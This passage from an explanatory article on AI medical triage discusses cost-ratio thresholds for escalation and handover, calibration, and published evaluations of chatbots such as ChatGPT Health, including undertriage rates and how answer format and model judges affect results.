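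*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) measures overall usefulness by the area under the whole decision curve, for thresholds from 0 to 100%. This seems a poor choice for emergency advice, because half of that range lies above 50%, where a wasted trip counts for more than a missed emergency. A plausible range is better, and Wynants and colleagues suggest finding one by asking people for sensible upper and lower limits on how many false alarms they would accept to find one true case.

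### When to hand a case to a person

A threshold on confidence comes from a similar comparison. If a system's answer has a probability *q* of being right, acting on it costs 1 − *q* times the cost of an error, while handing the case over costs the reviewer's time. The system should hand over when

$$q < 1 - \frac{\text{cost of handing over}}{\text{cost of an error}}$$

If an error causes four times as much loss as a handover, the confidence threshold is 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold minimises expected loss when the system's confidence is accurate. The expected loss from acting falls as confidence rises and equals the loss from a handover at 75%, so handing over is better below that point and acting is better above it.

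Their second theorem covers a system whose confidence is off by a constant amount. If a system always overstates its chance of being right by ten percentage points, a threshold of 75% stated confidence makes it hand over only when its true chance is below 65%. It therefore acts on cases with a true chance between 65% and 75%, which should go to a reviewer. At a true 70%, acting has an expected loss of 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 handovers, compared with 1 for handing over. An underconfident system hands over cases it should settle itself. The larger the bias in either direction, the more cases are misrouted and the greater the loss from each.

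The same shift affects a threshold on need. If a system understates every probability of an emergency by five points, a 9% threshold triggers escalation at a true probability of 14%. Changing the threshold corrects for a steady bias. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models they tested ranked cases well but stated poorly calibrated probabilities, and they recommend choosing each model's threshold from cases that experts have reviewed. This works only while the ranking remains informative and the relation between stated and true risk stays the same, so someone has to recheck the threshold against newly reviewed cases from time to time.

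DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that costs are known and fixed. Their reviewer is also right by definition, because the system's task is to predict what the human wants. A triage nurse can be wrong, and if the reviewer errs in 5% of cases and those errors cost as much as the system's, the confidence threshold in the example drops from 75% to 70%.

The rule also treats every error as equally bad, which is why a confidence threshold could leave the man with asthma at home. Weighting the two errors separately solves this. Suppose a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a wasted trip, a review is half as bad as a wasted trip, and the reviewer is reliable. Review is then better than staying at home if the probability of an emergency is above 5%, and better than going straight to the emergency department if it is below 50%. At 20%, the man's case goes to a human reviewer. The range between 5%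 and 50% corresponds to Pauker and Kassirer's middle band, with human review in place of the test.

### Whose costs count

The analysis so far takes the cost ratio as given, but people disagree about it for good reasons. The person having the heart attack bears most of the harm from a miss. The burden of a false alarm is shared among the patient, who may lose a night and receive a bill, other patients, who wait longer, the staff, and whoever pays for the visit. Yamin and colleagues argue that no ratio is correct for everyone. A busy city hospital and an isolated clinic could reasonably choose different ratios, as could a parent worrying over a child at night and the public body that pays for the visit.

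Wynants and colleagues say that physicians also tend to value outcomes differently from patients, whose views "ultimately matter more". Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this in the formula by multiplying the harm of treatment by the weight the patient gives it, so a patient who minds that harm twice as much has twice the threshold. But a patient's own ratio leaves out other patients waiting for care. Wynants and colleagues note that where waiting lists are long, false alarms delay care for patients who need it and should count for more.

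Often nobody states a ratio. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, says that decision makers in health care are often unaware of theirs or reluctant to reveal it. The *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022) makes a similar point about aviation security, where officials' implicit trade-offs may be neither the safest nor acceptable to everyone affected. Language models have implicit ratios too. Any threshold implies a ratio, so refusing to choose a number because it is controversial doesn't avoid the controversy.

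Limited staff can prevent a service from using the threshold implied by the ratio people agreed on. Millard and colleagues mention that a fixed budget may call for a threshold based on the number of cases the service can handle. Suppose a system has the same discrimination as A and B, and reviewers can take 210 of every 10,000 cases. At 1% prevalence, reviewing the 210 cases most likely to be emergencies happens to match the one-in-eleven threshold. If prevalence rises to 10%, perhaps during an epidemic, the same 210 places go to cases with a probability above about 88%, and four out of five emergencies get no review. The service then behaves as if a false alarm were seven times worse than a miss. In a sense it is, because each false alarm now takes a place that could have gone to a near-certain emergency. The remedy is more reviewers, and the gap between the threshold people want and the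 one current staffing allows is a fair measure of how many are needed.

A further objection is that false alarms can make people less responsive to later warnings. Hospital alerts and trials of advice provide evidence of this effect, which the simple rule ignores because it treats each case separately. Suppose people follow half of A's warnings but 90% of B's. Among 100 emergencies, A then gets about 48 people to hospital and B gets 63. A also causes more wasted trips, so B is the better assistant however much worse a missed emergency is than a wasted trip.

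### A cautious default or a local choice

Cancer referral in England and Wales shows the appeal and the weakness of a single fixed threshold. In 2015 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes the clinical guidelines there, lowered its threshold for urgent referral from a 5% risk of cancer to 3%, with a few exceptions. By the cost-ratio rule, the change made one timely referral worth about 32 unnecessary ones, up from 19. According to Nicholson and colleagues, the new figure came from a clinical consensus that balanced earlier diagnosis against patients' anxiety and an overburdened health service, and the change lacks robust evaluation. They argue that a cheap and harmless test justifies a lower threshold than an endoscopy does, and would use cost-effectiveness analysis to set a threshold for each type of cancer. They accept a fixed threshold where no evidence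 supports an alternative.

Consumer chatbots often have no stated priorities to work from, because the developer rarely knows how full the nearest hospital is and a frightened user is in no state to specify a cost ratio. Yamin and colleagues recommend that such a system either ask for priorities or apply a clearly stated default that puts safety first. Publishing the default also lets outsiders check whether the product follows it. But a ratio cautious enough for a person living alone, hours from a hospital, will send many people in a city to the emergency department unnecessarily.

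A hospital or telephone service can choose a better threshold by using its own cases. In the procedure Yamin and colleagues describe, clinicians review a modest sample of local cases and name a target ratio, and a search then finds the threshold with the lowest total loss for that model. The sample needs enough emergencies, because with only ten, a single unusual case can move the threshold a long way. Wynants and colleagues warn that a threshold fitted to a small or moderate data set may not be the best one in the next sample. Local choice also lets a service under financial pressure raise its threshold and describe the change as adaptation to local needs.

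The two approaches are compatible if a service uses the cautious default until it has reviewed its own cases, then publishes its cost ratio and the resulting hit rate and false-alarm rate. Patients could then see how many unnecessary visits the service will accept to avoid one missed case.

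## Tests on written medical cases

Researchers usually measure a service's hit rate and false-alarm rate by testing it on written cases. Clinicians write short descriptions of patients, known as vignettes, and agree on how urgently each patient needs care. Researchers then give the descriptions to the system and compare its advice with the clinicians' answer. Kopka, Napierala and colleagues (2024), in *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, date the approach to 2015, when Semigran and colleagues wrote 45 cases from textbooks and other medical sources to test symptom checkers. Many later studies reused those cases or wrote new ones in a similar way.

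Because urgency is a scale, an error has a direction and a size. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tests chatbots on 112 cases, numbers the four levels of urgency from 1 to 4, and subtracts the right level from the recommended one. A score of −1 means the advice was one level too mild, and +2 means two levels too urgent. The average shows whether a chatbot's advice tends to be too mild or too urgent, but opposite errors cancel out, so the researchers also measure the size of each error without its sign. At the ends of the scale, errors can go only one way, since no level is more urgent than an emergency or less urgent than home care.

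The chatbots in that test also had to state their confidence. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of 1,665 ratings, including those for all 23 emergencies they undertriaged. A rule that handed low-confidence cases to a person would not have caught any of these emergencies.

### The ChatGPT Health study

The case of the man with asthma comes from a test of ChatGPT Health that Ramaswamy and colleagues ran from 9 to 11 January 2026, starting two days after OpenAI launched it. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood tests, vital signs and a physical examination. Each of the 60 descriptions had 16 variants, covering every combination of four factors: the patient's sex (man or woman), the patient's race (Black or white), whether the patient reported someone else's opinion of the symptoms, and whether the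 patient faced an obstacle to care such as limited insurance. The test produced 960 responses, each from a new conversation.

Three physicians independently used clinical guidelines to choose the right level of urgency for each description, and they agreed closely. They settled on a single level for half the descriptions and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the rest. The prompt made ChatGPT Health pick exactly one level, a format whose effect on the results is disputed. The table covers the descriptions with a single right answer.

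| Right level | Scenarios | Responses | Correct | Too mild | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home care | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | | 64.8% |
| Doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | |

Of the 64 responses to emergencies, 33 told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Of the 128 responses to patients who needed only home care, 83 recommended more care, usually a doctor's appointment within weeks and never the emergency department.

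Both kinds of error moved recommendations towards the middle of the scale. ChatGPT Health recommended a doctor on little evidence, but apparently recommended the emergency department only on a lot of evidence. Random errors would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because the middle levels can go wrong in two directions and the extremes in only one. An average would hide the shift towards the middle. Of the 480 responses in the table, 119 were too urgent and 43 too mild, so if every error was one level, the average error is +0.16 and the system looks slightly cautious.

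### Two emergencies behind the headline figure

The 64 emergency responses came from only four descriptions of two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The next table shows how many responses were too mild and includes a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies.

| Emergency | Symptoms only | With test results |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
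| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis, torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. ChatGPT Health undertriaged asthma in 87.5% of responses and ketoacidosis in 15.6%, so the overall rate of 52% is far from the rate for either illness.

Ramaswamy and colleagues added the textbook emergencies during peer review. With all six illnesses included, undertriage falls to 33 of 192 responses, or 17%, and one reviewer said the product then seemed to do better in emergencies than the paper had first suggested. But 17% is no better an estimate of the share of real emergencies the product would miss, because it depends just as much on which illnesses the researchers picked.

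The perfect score on textbook emergencies also rests on only four illnesses. If the product would miss a share *p* of such illnesses, the chance that it catches all four in a random sample is (1 − *p*)⁴, which is still 5% when *p* is 53%. The 16 variants of each description add little evidence because they rarely changed the answer. The same reviewer objected that the product had therefore not really faced 960 tests. Treating the 64 emergency responses as independent would give the 52% a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, which is far too narrow for a claim about emergencies in general.

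The study does establish a repeatable failure on one dangerous case. ChatGPT Health's responses identified the man's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then discounted it because he could still speak in full sentences. A similar failure occurred with ketoacidosis. When the description included only symptoms, every response recommended the emergency department. When it also included blood results that confirmed the illness, 5 of 16 responses recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, often after calling the illness early or mild.

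Test results were more useful in minor illness. For a sore throat, 13 of 16 responses were too urgent when the description gave only symptoms, compared with none when it included a negative strep test. Across all four home-care scenarios, overtriage fell from 95% to 34% with test results. Most people at home have no test results, so the 95% rate is probably closer to what they would experience with these complaints.

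A uniformly high threshold for recommending the emergency department doesn't fit the results well either. ChatGPT Health recommended it in 35 responses where seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours was the right answer. Ramaswamy and colleagues' breakdown by specialty implies that 22 of the 35 concerned one scenario, Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness on one side of the face that can look like a stroke. The product seems to have escalated cases that resembled a textbook emergency and under-escalated an emergency that didn't. That looks more like poor discrimination than a misplaced threshold, although a handful of scenarios is too few to be sure.

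### Borderline cases and small changes in wording

Where the physicians accepted two levels of urgency, neither answer is an error, so the choice between them is some evidence of the system's threshold. In the 12 scenarios where both the emergency department and a doctor within 24 to 48 hours were acceptable, ChatGPT Health chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time. Someone who thinks a missed emergency is much worse than an unnecessary trip would probably favor the emergency department.

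The borderline cases were also where other people's opinions affected the advice. Some variants added a remark such as "My friend said it's nothing serious." The recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 responses with such a remark, compared with 8 of 240 without one. Only 21 of these 40 shifts were towards less urgent care, and the remarks included false alarms. The evidence that remarks changed the advice is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they made it less urgent. The abstract, however, describes the effect as one of family or friends playing down symptoms, with most shifts towards less urgent care. In the clear cases that needed a doctor within 24 to 48 hours or the emergency department, undertriage was slightly less common with a remark (15 of 112 responses) than without one (20 of 112), but the difference could be chance.

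Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but the uncertainty is wide. The results are compatible with undertriage being from 8 percentage points less common to 14 points more common for Black patients than for white patients.

Controlled changes like these are the main strength of written cases. If two versions of a case differ in one remark and the advice changes consistently, the remark caused the change, even if the physicians' reference standard is wrong. It is harder to tell whether the remark should have changed the advice. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by also giving the altered cases to physicians. They changed or removed the patient's gender, or made the description more emotional or more hesitant. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

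The researchers then looked only at cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation had stayed the same. The physicians' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on the altered versions, while GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B, an older open model, lost 13. GPT-4o had been slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases, so high accuracy there did not guarantee consistent advice. Most of the five models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians. However, GPT-4o wrote the altered versions, and real patients may express worry differently.

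### Comparing models on the same cases

In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to three chatbots (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). Two thirds of the questions came from public patient enquiries and the rest from an expert panel, which also set an acceptable range of urgency for each question. A third of the questions described emergencies. The chatbots answered in their own words, and two respiratory physicians judged the replies without knowing which chatbot had written them.

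| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undertriage, all 150 questions | 4.7% | 9.3% | 13.3% |
| Undertriage, 50 emergencies | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Overtriage, all 150 questions | 5.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |
| Same clinical advice when asked again | 94.0% | 89.3% | 84.7% |

The undertriage rates for all 150 questions are low partly because they include home-care questions, which a chatbot can't undertriage. The rates for emergencies are nearly twice as high. If the chatbots differed only in their thresholds, the one with the most undertriage should have had the least overtriage. Grok 4.1 had the most of both, which suggests it is worse at telling urgent cases from less urgent ones, but the differences in overtriage are small enough to be due to chance.

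The last row matters because a user normally gets one reply, not an average. But a model can also be consistently wrong. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, Harada (2026) made a model's replies to Japanese case descriptions more reproducible, but the model still undertriaged urgent symptoms.

*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports better results. The researchers gave each of six models the same 50 cases three times, in Chinese, and included misleading details such as relatives playing down the symptoms. Hit rates for emergencies ranged from 93% to 100%, and false-alarm rates from 0% to 4%. Half of the cases were emergencies, so a program that always answered "go now" would catch every emergency but have an overall accuracy of only 50%. The six models' overall accuracies were between 81% and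 94%. They had the most difficulty at the lower threshold, between home care and a routine appointment, where the weakest model recognised only 52% of the home-care cases.

The "go now" comparison is even more useful for small tests. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* (Psilopatis, Emons and colleagues, 2026) tested three systems on 20 cases of women having cancer treatment. All three systems caught all 12 urgent cases. Their overall accuracies were 70%, 75% and 80%, compared with 60% for calling every case urgent. Because there were only 12 urgent cases, a system's true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be as high as 22%.

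### Real emergency department records

Agreement with physicians was much lower when researchers used hospital records instead of purpose-written cases. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on records of 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki. Each model received the patient's age and symptoms, plus any vital signs and level of consciousness that staff had recorded, and assigned one of five urgency levels. The researchers compared the model's choice with the level a physician had assigned when the patient arrived.

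The models matched the physician's level in 34% to 59% of cases. The chatbots in the respiratory study, which also used five levels, matched the reference level exactly in 63% to 77% of cases. Nedos and colleagues also calculated weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements most, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5 Instant to 0.47 for DeepSeek. All seven models overtriaged on average, by 0.15 to 0.74 of a level.

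Several differences besides the use of real patients could explain the gap. The test used older models, from 2025, and the records sometimes lacked vital signs. All the patients had already come to an emergency department, so the models had to make finer distinctions than between a cold and a heart attack. The reference standard was usually the decision of a single physician who had seen the patient, and some of the disagreements may have been the physician's mistakes. However, the test kept cases without a clear answer, while Xiao and colleagues discarded questions if the experts couldn't agree on the answer.

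The models also predicted whether the physicians would admit each patient to hospital. There are enough patients to separate discrimination from the threshold. The table gives d' and c for three of the models, calculated from the approximate rates that Nedos and colleagues report.

| Model | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75% | 24% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3 | 79% | 43% | 1.0 | −0.3 |
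| GPT-5 Instant | below 25% | 15% | below 0.4 | above +0.8 |

Qwen 3 was somewhat worse than Claude Sonnet 4 at telling the groups apart and had a much lower threshold for admission. GPT-5 Instant had a high threshold for admission and could barely tell the groups apart, so lowering its threshold would mostly have added false alarms. Yet it tended slightly towards overtriage on the five-level scale, so a model's bias on one decision is a poor guide to its bias on another, even for the same patients.

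### What a finished case leaves out

An OpenAI spokesperson, Brianna Bower, told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the ChatGPT Health study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold." The company also said it continuously updates the model, according to Pulse, a news site for health professionals. Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that they didn't test real conversations, but argue that if a system misses emergencies described completely and clearly, it is unlikely to do better with the partial accounts people give.

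That argument is plausible, but there is some evidence against it. Kopka and colleagues compared results on the 45 cases from 2015 with results on 45 cases taken from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors about their symptoms. Lay people, symptom checkers and language models were all more accurate on the patients' own descriptions and gave unsafe advice less often. When they erred, they were more likely to overtriage. The ranking of the best symptom checkers and models also changed. The comparison shows that written cases can make a system look worse than it is. But because the two sets differ in illnesses as well as language, it doesn't show what would happen if patients described the asthma attack themselves.

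A clinician who invents a case can combine details that rarely occur together. Kopka and colleagues point out that shortness of breath and chest pain probably mean a heart attack in an 85-year-old and a panic attack in a 20-year-old. Changing only the patient's age in a test case shows the effect of age clearly, but may create combinations that would rarely arise when the system is in use.

A complete written case also removes the need to ask questions. Hua and colleagues rebuilt 500 cases so that the patient reveals information in stages, and tested 11 models at each stage. When the right next step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of replies did so, even with an instruction to be brief, safe and focused on action. Many replies recommended care too soon. A model can therefore have a sensible threshold for complete cases and still apply it before it has enough information.

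*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in conversations between nurses and patients. Given complete hospital records, six models reached weighted kappas of 0.59 to 0.70. In a separate test, the models read 50 simulated conversations in stages and decided when they had seen enough. The best model's kappa was 0.295, while three experienced clinicians, who tended to wait longer, each reached at least 0.887. Removing the opening exchange, in which the patient states the main complaint, changed the models' answers, but removing later exchanges made almost no difference. The models' answers also clustered in the middle of the scale, as ChatGPT Health's did.

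Tests with a high share of emergencies can overstate how often an emergency recommendation would be right in ordinary use. In the urology test, where half the cases were emergencies, 96% of ChatGPT's emergency recommendations were right. If only 1% of cases were emergencies, the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would make only 20% of them right. The 20% figure assumes that people without an emergency resemble the test's 25 non-emergencies, which the researchers chose partly because they were borderline. Written cases also can't show whether anyone would follow the advice.

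A single wrong recommendation isn't enough to tell whether ChatGPT Health misjudged the asthma attack or recognised the danger but applied too high a threshold. Yamin and colleagues used the same cases to distinguish between these explanations in several models.

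## How the format of a test changes the result

ChatGPT Health's advice about the asthma attack may also have depended on the format of the test. The prompt told it to choose one letter, from A for home care to D for the emergency department, even if it would normally ask questions first. A peer reviewer suggested letting it answer in its own words, then sorting the replies into the four levels. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the letters because they make scoring reproducible and need less interpretation. They conceded that forcing a choice may change how much the product hedges, and didn't test any other wording of the prompt.

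### One asthma attack in two formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested whether forcing models to answer with a letter caused the errors. They published a first version in March 2026 and revised it heavily in October. The March experiment used 17 scenarios that language models wrote under a physician's direction. Five models answered each scenario ten times under exam-style instructions that required a letter and ten times as an ordinary patient message. Average accuracy was 63.6% with the exam-style instructions and 70.1% with the patient messages.

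The asthma scenario produced a much larger difference. The table shows how often each model recommended the emergency department, usually out of 25 trials.

| Model | Letter required | Own words | Letter and all other exam-style instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
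| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In a smaller test on asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, the researchers added the other instructions one at a time. Telling the model to use only the information in the message, forbidding questions and limiting the answer to 150 words made little difference. Removing the requirement to answer with a letter raised GPT-5.2's score from 5 correct answers out of 10 to 10, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 6 to 10.

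The wording of the case also affected the results. When the models had to answer with a letter, all five were right in every trial if the patient's message was very short. With a longer, more realistic message, they were right in 12 of 25 trials when answering with a letter and 20 of 25 when answering in their own words. Claude Opus 4.6, which made no errors in the table above, was wrong in all five letter trials with the realistic message. A score of 0% or 100% on one scenario therefore applies only to the wording tested.

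The experiment shows that requiring a model to answer with a letter can produce this kind of failure, but not that it did so in ChatGPT Health, because the researchers tested the underlying type of model through an API without access to the product's configuration. They also used new scenarios and had other language models judge the free-text replies.

### The original cases reverse the result

The March version's title named the evaluation format as the cause, "not model capability". The October version's title reads "not only model capability", because a second experiment had produced the opposite result. In that experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave six models the 60 descriptions from the ChatGPT Health study. They also rewrote each description as an ordinary patient message, had a physician check the rewrites, and replaced eight of them.

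| Format | Accuracy, all 60 descriptions | Undertriage, 4 emergency descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, letter required | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient message, own words | 78.7% | 50% |
| Patient message, letter required | 84.4% | 21% |

Accuracy is an imprecise measure here because "See a doctor within 24–48 hours" is an acceptable answer for 38 of the 60 descriptions, so a program that always gave it would score 63%. The undertriage column is more informative, although it covers only asthma and ketoacidosis. Given the same patient message, the models undertriaged far more often when they answered in their own words than when they chose a letter.

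All the undertriaged free-text replies told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "go to the emergency department now", and the judges rated these replies at the milder level. Whether that is a dangerous error depends on the illness and on where the patient goes. Ramaswamy and colleagues say that even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency with no outpatient treatment, so a patient who visits a clinic first would lose time getting to hospital.

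In 60% of these replies, the advice to escalate depended on something the patient was asked to check. A test that ends after one message can't score what would have happened next. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend letting the model ask its questions, giving it scripted answers, and only then scoring its advice.

The 17% in the table is also not directly comparable with the 52% reported for ChatGPT Health. The replication used one variant of each of the four descriptions instead of 16, and ChatGPT Health had made one error on those four variants.

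### Conversation lowers overtriage and raises undertriage

*AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats on a much larger scale. It combined 914 cases from five public collections, including forum posts by patients, conversations with chatbots and cases from the ChatGPT Health study. Where a case had no usable label, five emergency physicians from a panel of 20 rated it independently. Twelve models answered every case both by choosing a letter and in conversation, and GPT-4.1 judged which level of urgency each conversational reply communicated.

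The main comparison covers 527 cases with a single right level, about half of them emergencies. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Undertriage: letter → conversation | Overtriage: letter → conversation | Accuracy: letter → conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% → 25.6% | 7.7% → 2.5% | 85.3% → 71.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% → 16.5% | 18.2% → 6.8% | 79.3% → 76.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% → 17.8% | 14.2% → 4.9% | 77.2% → 77.2% |
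| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.2% → 14.0% | 25.1% → 8.0% | 70.8% → 78.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.4% → 35.7% | 31.3% → 2.5% | 53.3% → 61.9% |

An appendix gives 25.0% instead of 25.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. All 12 models changed in the same direction. When a model's two answers to a case differed, the conversational one was less urgent 91% of the time on average. A higher escalation threshold would produce this pattern of more undertriage and less overtriage.

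This change can't be seen from accuracy alone. GPT-5.4 was equally accurate in both formats although its undertriage doubled, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate in conversation although its undertriage more than tripled. For every 100 cases, Gemini 2.5 Flash overtriaged about 17 fewer in conversation than in the letter format and undertriaged 10 more. On this mix of cases, the letter format is preferable if an undertriaged case is more than 1.7 times as bad as an overtriaged one.

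These results are compatible with the March experiment. The asthma case entered the dispute because ChatGPT Health had failed on it, and a change of format can hardly lower a model's score on a case it nearly always gets wrong by letter. Linzmayer and colleagues didn't choose their emergencies because a model had failed on them. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised 260 of 262 emergencies by letter, so switching to conversation could barely raise its score but could lower it a lot.

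Hedging explains much of the loss in accuracy. In emergencies, conversational replies often began by suggesting a call to the doctor or a visit to urgent care, and only later listed reasons to go to an emergency department. The judge was told to score the main recommendation, and to count a reply as emergency advice only if it contained a clear and direct referral. For a mild complaint, "rest, and see a doctor if it gets worse" is good advice, so accuracy on the two milder levels was higher in conversation.

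The formats also gave the models different information. The letter prompt defined each level and described the emergency department as being for people who need its tests, monitoring or immediate treatment. The conversational prompts did not define the levels, and those for the forum posts and chatbot conversations added no question about urgency. Some of the difference between formats may therefore come from telling the model what the levels mean, or just from mentioning the emergency department as an option. The conversational figures are probably more relevant to people who use chatbots, since few users supply a scale with definitions.

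### How judges read a reply

Unlike a multiple-choice letter, a paragraph of advice has to be interpreted to determine what it recommends. To check GPT-4.1's interpretations, two of the AcuityBench researchers independently labelled 132 replies without seeing its labels. GPT-4.1 agreed exactly with one researcher on 75% of replies and with the other on 84%, while the two researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Each comparison excludes replies that a researcher marked as committing to no level, which one did for 15 replies and the other for only one.

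The judge did not consistently rate replies as milder than the people did, so bias in the judge probably doesn't explain the undertriage. Random misreadings could contribute, because a reply that recommends the emergency department can only be misread as something milder. But random misreadings would also add overtriage in home-care cases, and overtriage fell in all 12 models.

The more important limitation is that the judge and the two researchers followed the same rubric. Their agreement shows that different readers can apply its rule about hedged advice fairly consistently, but not what a frightened patient would do after reading the reply. A patient who stops reading at "call your doctor" may miss the later sentence about going to hospital and not go.

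In other studies, some model judges were stricter than clinicians and others were more lenient. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.2 gave the output of emergency triage tools lower marks than clinicians did, and its agreement with them was only about 0.19, where 1 is perfect. On the outputs where the researchers also showed it clinicians' own answers, agreement rose to 0.22. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model judges accepted more replies than the stricter of two independent clinicians. These judges assessed the quality of replies, which is harder than reading off a level of urgency, so AcuityBench's better agreement is plausible.

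Using several model judges doesn't correct a bias they all share. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) reports agreement of about 0.65 among three model judges on risks involving urgency and triage, compared with 0.31 on overconfident statements. These figures measure only whether the judges agree with one another, so all three could still be too lenient. Agreement with experts also depends on how a study counts it. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but the majority of experts in only 51%.

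A score for free-text advice depends on both the model's threshold for recommending escalation and the judge's threshold for what counts as such a recommendation. A judge with a low threshold can make a model that rarely recommends escalation seem to recommend it readily. Reporting how often the judge and clinicians disagree, and in which direction, shows how large this effect might be.

### Looking inside the models

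*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the format changes how a model understands a case or how it picks an answer. The study used the same 60 descriptions and three small open models. Answering in free text instead of having to choose a letter raised Gemma 3 4B's accuracy by 17 percentage points and lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 10. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was about 7 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

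The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish emergencies from other cases using a model's internal activity. With activity from the case description, the probe achieved an area under the ROC curve between 0.95 and 1.00 in both formats. The similarity between formats is partly guaranteed because these models process text from left to right. The instruction to choose a letter came after the description, so it couldn't affect how the models processed the description.

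Just before the answer letter, the probe's score fell to 0.87 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 (close to chance) for Qwen3-8B. Another tool, which turns internal activity into written descriptions, was available only for the 12B model. It described the activity at the case text as mainly medical and that just before the letter as mainly about the multiple-choice format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the strongest signs of the format effect appear where the model selects its answer.

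The probe results give this conclusion only limited support. The probe did about as badly just before a free-text reply, with scores of 0.88, 0.80 and 0.49, so the weaker signal can't explain why the formats gave different answers. Qwen3-8B also chose an acceptable letter in 75% of the cases despite the probe's near-chance score, which suggests that it used information the probe didn't detect. When the researchers altered the internal features associated with the format in Gemma 3 4B, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed.

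Changing the order of the options had a much clearer effect. In 13 of the 14 cases that Gemma 3 4B got right only in free text, it had chosen "within weeks" by letter when the right answer was "within 24–48 hours". When the researchers tried every possible order of the four options, its average accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, close to the 71.7% it achieved in free text. The model had no general preference for the letter B, so the problem came from combining that answer with its usual position. Shuffling made little difference to the other two models. Shuffling the options is an easy check for any triage test that always lists them from mildest to most urgent.

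The study also shows how a four-level scale can misrepresent a conditional answer. Gemma 3 12B told one patient with symptoms of high blood pressure to go to the emergency department, a clinic the same or next day, or a doctor within two weeks, depending on a reading the patient had not yet supplied. When the model judges were allowed to label replies "deferred", they gave that label to this reply and three others. A clinician judged three of the four deferrals appropriate, but criticised a reply in the asthma case for putting off the decision when the patient needed a definite urgent recommendation.

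### When physicians disagree

All the undertriage figures so far depend on each case having a right answer. The three physicians in the ChatGPT Health study agreed closely (0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), but they worked from guidelines that one of them had compiled. AcuityBench's emergency physicians rated 667 cases, and their agreement was 0.55 on a similar measure. Linzmayer and colleagues classed 217 of those cases as ambiguous and left them out of the accuracy scores. In 70 of them, the ratings ranged from home care to the emergency department.

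Ambiguity was most common in messages patients had written themselves. It affected 37% of the Reddit posts and 17% of the chatbot conversations. A benchmark that keeps only the clear cases therefore discards many of the messages for which a chatbot's threshold matters most.

Even the "consensus" cases contain some disagreement. The benchmark excludes a case when the average squared distance between pairs of ratings is above 0.75. If three physicians choose the emergency department and two choose a doctor within 24–48 hours, that average is 0.6, so the case stays in. The benchmark then treats the majority's answer as correct and scores a model that agrees with the other two physicians as having undertriaged an emergency.

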